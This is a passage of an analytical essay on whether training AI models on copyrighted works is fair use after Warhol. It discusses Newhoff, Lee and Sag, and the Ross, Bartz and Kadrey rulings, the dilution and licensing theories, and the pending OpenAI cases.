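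Newhoff opposes blanket rules on fair use, although his authorship argument sounds absolute. He wrote that calling AI training "inherently fair use" is "anathema" to a doctrine that depends on the facts of each case. He applied the same principle to his own side when the chief executive of Condé Nast asked senators to clarify that AI companies' use of publishers' content is not fair. In The Illusion of More's *"Fair Use" Is Not a Great Business Plan*, he argued that such a law would be unjust to a developer whose facts supported the defence. If existing law left a new harm without a remedy, he thought Congress should write a separate provision and leave section 107 alone.

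### Lee and Sag on the purpose of training

Edward Lee, a law professor, argues that developing a new technology is itself a further purpose. In Lee's account of the history of AI research, university researchers discovered that larger and more varied datasets made models better, and companies later began using such datasets too. If a university that copies books to build a model has a transformative purpose, Lee argues, courts cannot hold that a company doing the same copying has none. The company's profits still count against it, but as a separate consideration. In Lee's view, letting people use the model to make new, non-infringing works makes the training more transformative.

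Lee also reads *Warhol* as a reason to separate training from the model's output. Because the justices judged only one use of Goldsmith's photograph, a court could find that training is fair use but that reproducing a song or article from the training data is infringement. This is a real problem for Newhoff, who moves quickly from what Udio produces to the purpose of the copies it trained on.

Both steps are weaker than Lee needs them to be. A university's research model and a company's song generator may differ in purpose even if their engineers copied identical files, just as "Orange Prince" would serve different purposes in an art magazine and on a tribute cover. "Developing AI" is also a very general purpose. If a court accepted it without asking what the AI is for, almost any new product would qualify, and footnote 18 warns against that.

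Training and output are also hard to separate completely. Newhoff cites Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar, who imagines a model trained on many pictures of apples, including some by Cézanne, whose work she supposes is still under copyright. She suggests that the fairness of the training may depend on whether a user asks for an apple or a Cézanne apple. Google Books supports her approach, since Leval judged the scanning together with the search results it made possible. But her approach creates a practical problem for both Newhoff and Lee. A developer copies the pictures once, before any user asks for anything, and a court cannot easily make the fairness of that copying depend on what each user later requests.

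Matthew Sag, another law professor, has a more precise theory. Copyright protects an author's original expression but leaves facts, ideas and styles free for anyone to use. Sag (2023) told a Senate hearing that training is usually fair use because it is "non-expressive," meaning that the developer copies works for a technical purpose and does not pass the works' original expression on to the public. He grouped training with earlier technologies such as search engines and reverse engineering.

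Sag can answer "recordings in, recordings out" with the example of reverse engineering. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's video games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Its games competed with Sega's, but that did not by itself settle the purpose of the copying. An appeals court found fair use because Accolade needed the copies to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect.

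The comparison is weaker when a developer wants the expression itself. Accolade needed technical facts about a console, while a music generator is valuable because it captures how recordings sound. Copyhype argues that generative AI exploits the expressive content of the works, and Charlesworth (2025) disputes that models learn only information that copyright doesn't protect. Sag's theory also assumes that protected expression stays inside the model. If users can regularly retrieve recognisable songs or passages, the use is no longer non-expressive.

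In assessing generative AI's claim to fair use, Sag (2024) also considers whether developers had lawful access to the works and whether their models cause "indirect expressive substitution", in which new material takes the place of human work without copying it. Such substitution is close to what worries Newhoff. But when Sag and two colleagues told the Federal Trade Commission that outputs unlike any training work are "lawful competition", Newhoff objected to the word "competition". He wrote that artists need one another and, unlike technology companies, do not want to capture the whole market. His objection does not identify a right that a non-infringing song violates, though it may be true of artists. Newhoff himself thinks it reasonable to expect that most generative AI output will not infringe.

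## How courts have treated these arguments

In 2025 three federal trial judges ruled on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works without permission. One ruled against the AI company, in a case about a legal search tool, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026. The other two found that training a language model is highly transformative, although Newhoff had argued that *Warhol* made such a finding hard to justify.

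### Headnotes for a rival search tool

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is about headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for court opinions on Westlaw, its research service. Ross, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passages they graded "great" were mostly the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The finished tool showed users only passages from court opinions, not headnotes.

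Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, withdrew much of his 2023 ruling, which had left fair use to a jury, and decided for Thomson Reuters. He applied *Warhol* directly and found that the first factor went against Ross because it had a commercial purpose and used the headnotes to build a competing research tool.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which Ross had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose", almost the same phrase as Sotomayor's. Ross had argued that lawyers read headnotes, while it used them only in training. The court granted that this was arguably a slight difference, but it considered the purpose of the finished product, and both Westlaw and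 Ross helped people find relevant law. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

The record labels want a court to reason the same way about Udio. The Third Circuit also wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but using headnotes was quicker.

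The case still differs considerably from Newhoff's. Ross's tool generated no new text, and some law firms dropped Westlaw for it, so nobody had to ask which work it replaced. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected other AI lawsuits to test the reasoning almost immediately. Rights holders were pleased, and the title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) expresses their view. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favours broad fair use, called the decision a disservice to the doctrine. In October Ross indicated that it would seek a new appellate hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026).

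### Anthropic's books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was the first ruling on a generative model. Three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept all of these files in a central library, from which its engineers chose sets of books for training.

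In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California cited *Warhol* for the rule that a court must judge each use of a work separately. He found the training transformative, "spectacularly so", and compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said such evidence would make this a different case. He distinguished *Ross* because the tool in that case did not write anything new.

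Alsup assumed, in the authors' favour, that the models had memorised their books and that Anthropic had picked those books for the quality of the writing. His ruling therefore depends on what reached the public rather than on Sag's theory that training is non-expressive.

Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without these books. He read *Warhol* as requiring an especially compelling reason in that situation, and he found one in the billions of words that training takes, which made using any one book "about as reasonable as the next." This is generous to Anthropic compared with the Third Circuit's later remark about ease, because the alternatives Alsup described, such as paying staff writers to produce good examples, were mainly more expensive. The two decisions are consistent only if Anthropic's purpose was so different from the books' purpose that Anthropic needed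 less justification, which Newhoff disputes.

Alsup found the scanned books to be fair use on a narrower ground, because Anthropic had paid for them, destroyed the paper copies and kept the scans to itself. But he refused to excuse the pirated library. Anthropic said it had downloaded those books for training. Alsup replied, again citing *Warhol*, that the objective use of a copy matters and not the user's intentions, and Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them. He also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought.

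Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* took the settlement and *Warhol* as a sign that the law may be shifting towards copyright owners. The settlement is weak evidence of such a shift on training, because Anthropic had already won on that issue and was paying for piracy. *Warhol* did affect the outcome, because its method of judging each use separately meant that in *Bartz* a fair use of the books did not excuse the way Anthropic got them. Lee welcomed the same method as a way to protect training from claims about output.

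### Meta's books

Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria asked, as *Warhol* requires, whether the use had a further purpose or different character, and found it highly transformative. People read the books for entertainment or education, while Llama is a tool that can do many kinds of work with text.

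Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about the fourth factor. He thought that AI-written books could swamp the market for human ones and that "market dilution will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor". Meta won because the authors suing it had hardly argued this point and offered no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria stressed that he had not found Meta's training lawful in general, only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

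Neither judge required the model's use of the books to involve commentary on them. Copyhype argues that this was Alsup's legal mistake, since a transformative use must relate to the original work. Newhoff's stricter reading of *Warhol* leads to the same criticism. But he also allows for new and useful tools that involve no commentary, and both judges in effect put language models in that category.

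### Newhoff's response

Three days after the Anthropic ruling, Newhoff (2025) objected to "oddities" in it in a post titled *Not So Fast*. On 7 July he replied to both decisions in *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, published on The Illusion of More. He called their findings on transformation "tautological", meaning that they lacked proper analysis. He argued that the judges were impressed by a remarkable technology and concluded from this that its purpose must be different.

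This is unfair to Alsup, who answered each of the authors' three arguments on the point. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* makes a better criticism, that Alsup ignored the commercial nature of the training. He discussed Anthropic's commercial status when he considered the scanned library, but not when he weighed the purpose of training, although *Warhol* requires courts to weigh a use's purpose against its commercial nature. Doing so might not have changed the result, given how transformative he thought the training was, but the omission means that *Bartz* does not fully apply the test that Newhoff says courts should follow.

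Newhoff also objected to *Kadrey*. He argued that if people use both the books and the model's output for entertainment and information, then "these are not different purposes", and Chhabria could not easily find both that the output competes with the books and that training has a different purpose.

The two findings are legally compatible. In a *Warhol* footnote that Alsup quoted, Sotomayor wrote that the first factor concerns whether two works have "substitutable purposes", while the fourth "focuses on actual or potential market substitution". She gave classroom copying as an example of a use for which the two factors can lead to different results, and a language model could be another. If people use it to write code, translate letters and summarise meetings, its general purpose is very different from a novel's, but a small share of users could still produce enough novels to hurt novelists.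 Lee (2025), who agrees with both June rulings, told a Senate committee that other factors might outweigh a transformative purpose in some AI cases.

Newhoff is still right that the two findings are in tension. Transformation is a matter of degree under *Warhol*, and evidence that a model's output competes with the training works is also evidence that their purposes overlap. Chhabria could have counted that evidence under both factors and called the training somewhat transformative. Newhoff's objection would be stronger if applied to a music generator such as Udio.

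### Market dilution

Newhoff's July post relies much more on the fourth factor than his writing about Udio did. The usual harm under that factor comes from a copy or an adaptation that people buy instead of the original. Dilution is harm from new works that repeat nothing from earlier ones. For example, a human novelist loses a sale when a reader who wants a romance novel picks one written by AI, or never finds the human novel among thousands of generated ones. Chhabria thought famous authors might not suffer much, because their readers look for them by name, but that lesser-known and new writers could.

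The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the idea in a May 2025 report on AI training, a few weeks before the June rulings. It noted that the statute refers to the effect on a work's potential market without limiting this to harm from copies, and it thought the speed and scale of AI output made the risk serious. The Office acknowledged that this was untested. It also said that training a general model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative. The report does not bind courts. The public comments it quoted on dilution included one from Newhoff: "a potential threat to 'authorship' cannot, by definition, 'promote the progress' of 'authorship.'"

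Alsup rejected the theory. He assumed that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing books, but said that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria said the comparison did not fit, because teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless books with almost no effort.

Another difference helps Newhoff more. A child who reads a book does not copy it, while a developer makes many copies, which infringe unless fair use excuses them. The fourth factor covers the effect of that copying, so if the copying produced the flood, a court has some basis in the statute for counting it. But copyright leaves genres and styles free to everyone, and courts already disregard some real losses. Under *Campbell*, the harm from a parody so harsh that nobody wants the original any more does not count under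 the fourth factor. Newhoff admitted that the industry's case against dilution "has some merit under traditional fair use analysis".

Proving dilution would also be difficult. A court has to compare the market with how it would have looked without the unlicensed copying, and a model trained only on licensed or very old works might also produce enough competing work to dilute the market. Suno, which now trains on licensed music, could harm musicians as much as it did before. An author would therefore need evidence that unlicensed books made the model a better competitor. There is some in *Bartz*, where Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly because customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly as the plaintiffs did.

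Newhoff wants courts to go beyond the market dilution theory and accept his authorship argument, though he doubts they can tell whether a given model mostly helps authors or replaces them. Since the developer has to prove fair use, that uncertainty should favour authors. It did not in *Kadrey*, because Meta offered evidence that its copying had done no harm and the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it.

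He also goes too far when he says that the many online videos combining a human script with AI-generated pictures "live outside the copyright system" because their makers earn a share of advertising revenue and do not depend on copyright. A human-written script has copyright whatever its author hopes to earn from it, and newspapers have long relied on advertising revenue too.

### Lost licence fees

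The fourth factor could also cover the fees that developers would have paid for permission to train. Bibas accepted this in *Ross*, where he held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Mills appears to overstate the Third Circuit's later decision in reporting that it ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. According to Brinsa, Thomson Reuters won on the fourth factor because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market.

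Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. Newhoff's July post quotes a response from Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance. Kupferschmid accepts that counting fees from a market that might never exist is circular, but says that companies already buy and sell training licences. The record in *Bartz* gives this some support. Anthropic had written to major publishers about licences before it decided to buy used books, and another large technology company soon reached a deal with one publisher. In a brief supporting Ross, Authors Alliance (2025) argued that courts should count only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Licensing deals with news agencies and record companies now make that standard easier to meet, at least for news and music.

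Real licensing deals do not refute Alsup's reasoning, however, because he assumed that a market for training licences could develop and still held that authors had no right to it, since the training was fair. Newhoff noticed the same link in *Tresona Multimedia v. Burbank High School*, a school choir case that Chhabria had cited, where the court said that a copyright owner cannot block transformative uses by offering licences for them. A lost fee therefore counts only if the use needed a licence, which depends largely on the first factor. If Newhoff loses on transformation, the licensing argument probably fails too. The dilution argument would survive, which makes it much more useful to him after the June rulings.

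### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next major decision may come from Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing a large group of copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. Each side has asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. He must follow the Second Circuit's decision in Google Books, but not the two June rulings or the Third Circuit's ruling.

The Justice Department filed a brief in favour of fair use in September 2026. That month, Ross pointed the Third Circuit to a statement by the department, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross soon afterwards. Stein is also free to disagree with the department.

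In October the Copyright Alliance, with which Newhoff has worked, filed a brief on the other side, arguing that *Warhol* has "significantly undermined" the fair use decisions OpenAI relies on and asking Stein not to follow *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. Newhoff reads *Warhol* the same way. This reading is more convincing for decisions that treated new expression as enough, such as *Cariou*, than for Google Books, which Sotomayor cited with approval. The Alliance spends several pages of its brief distinguishing Google Books on its facts.

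The Copyright Alliance also offers Stein a way to rule for the authors and publishers without resolving how *Warhol* affects the first factor. It argues that even if training is transformative, that would not decide the case, and that the existing trade in training licences shows market harm. Stein had not ruled when the Alliance filed its brief.
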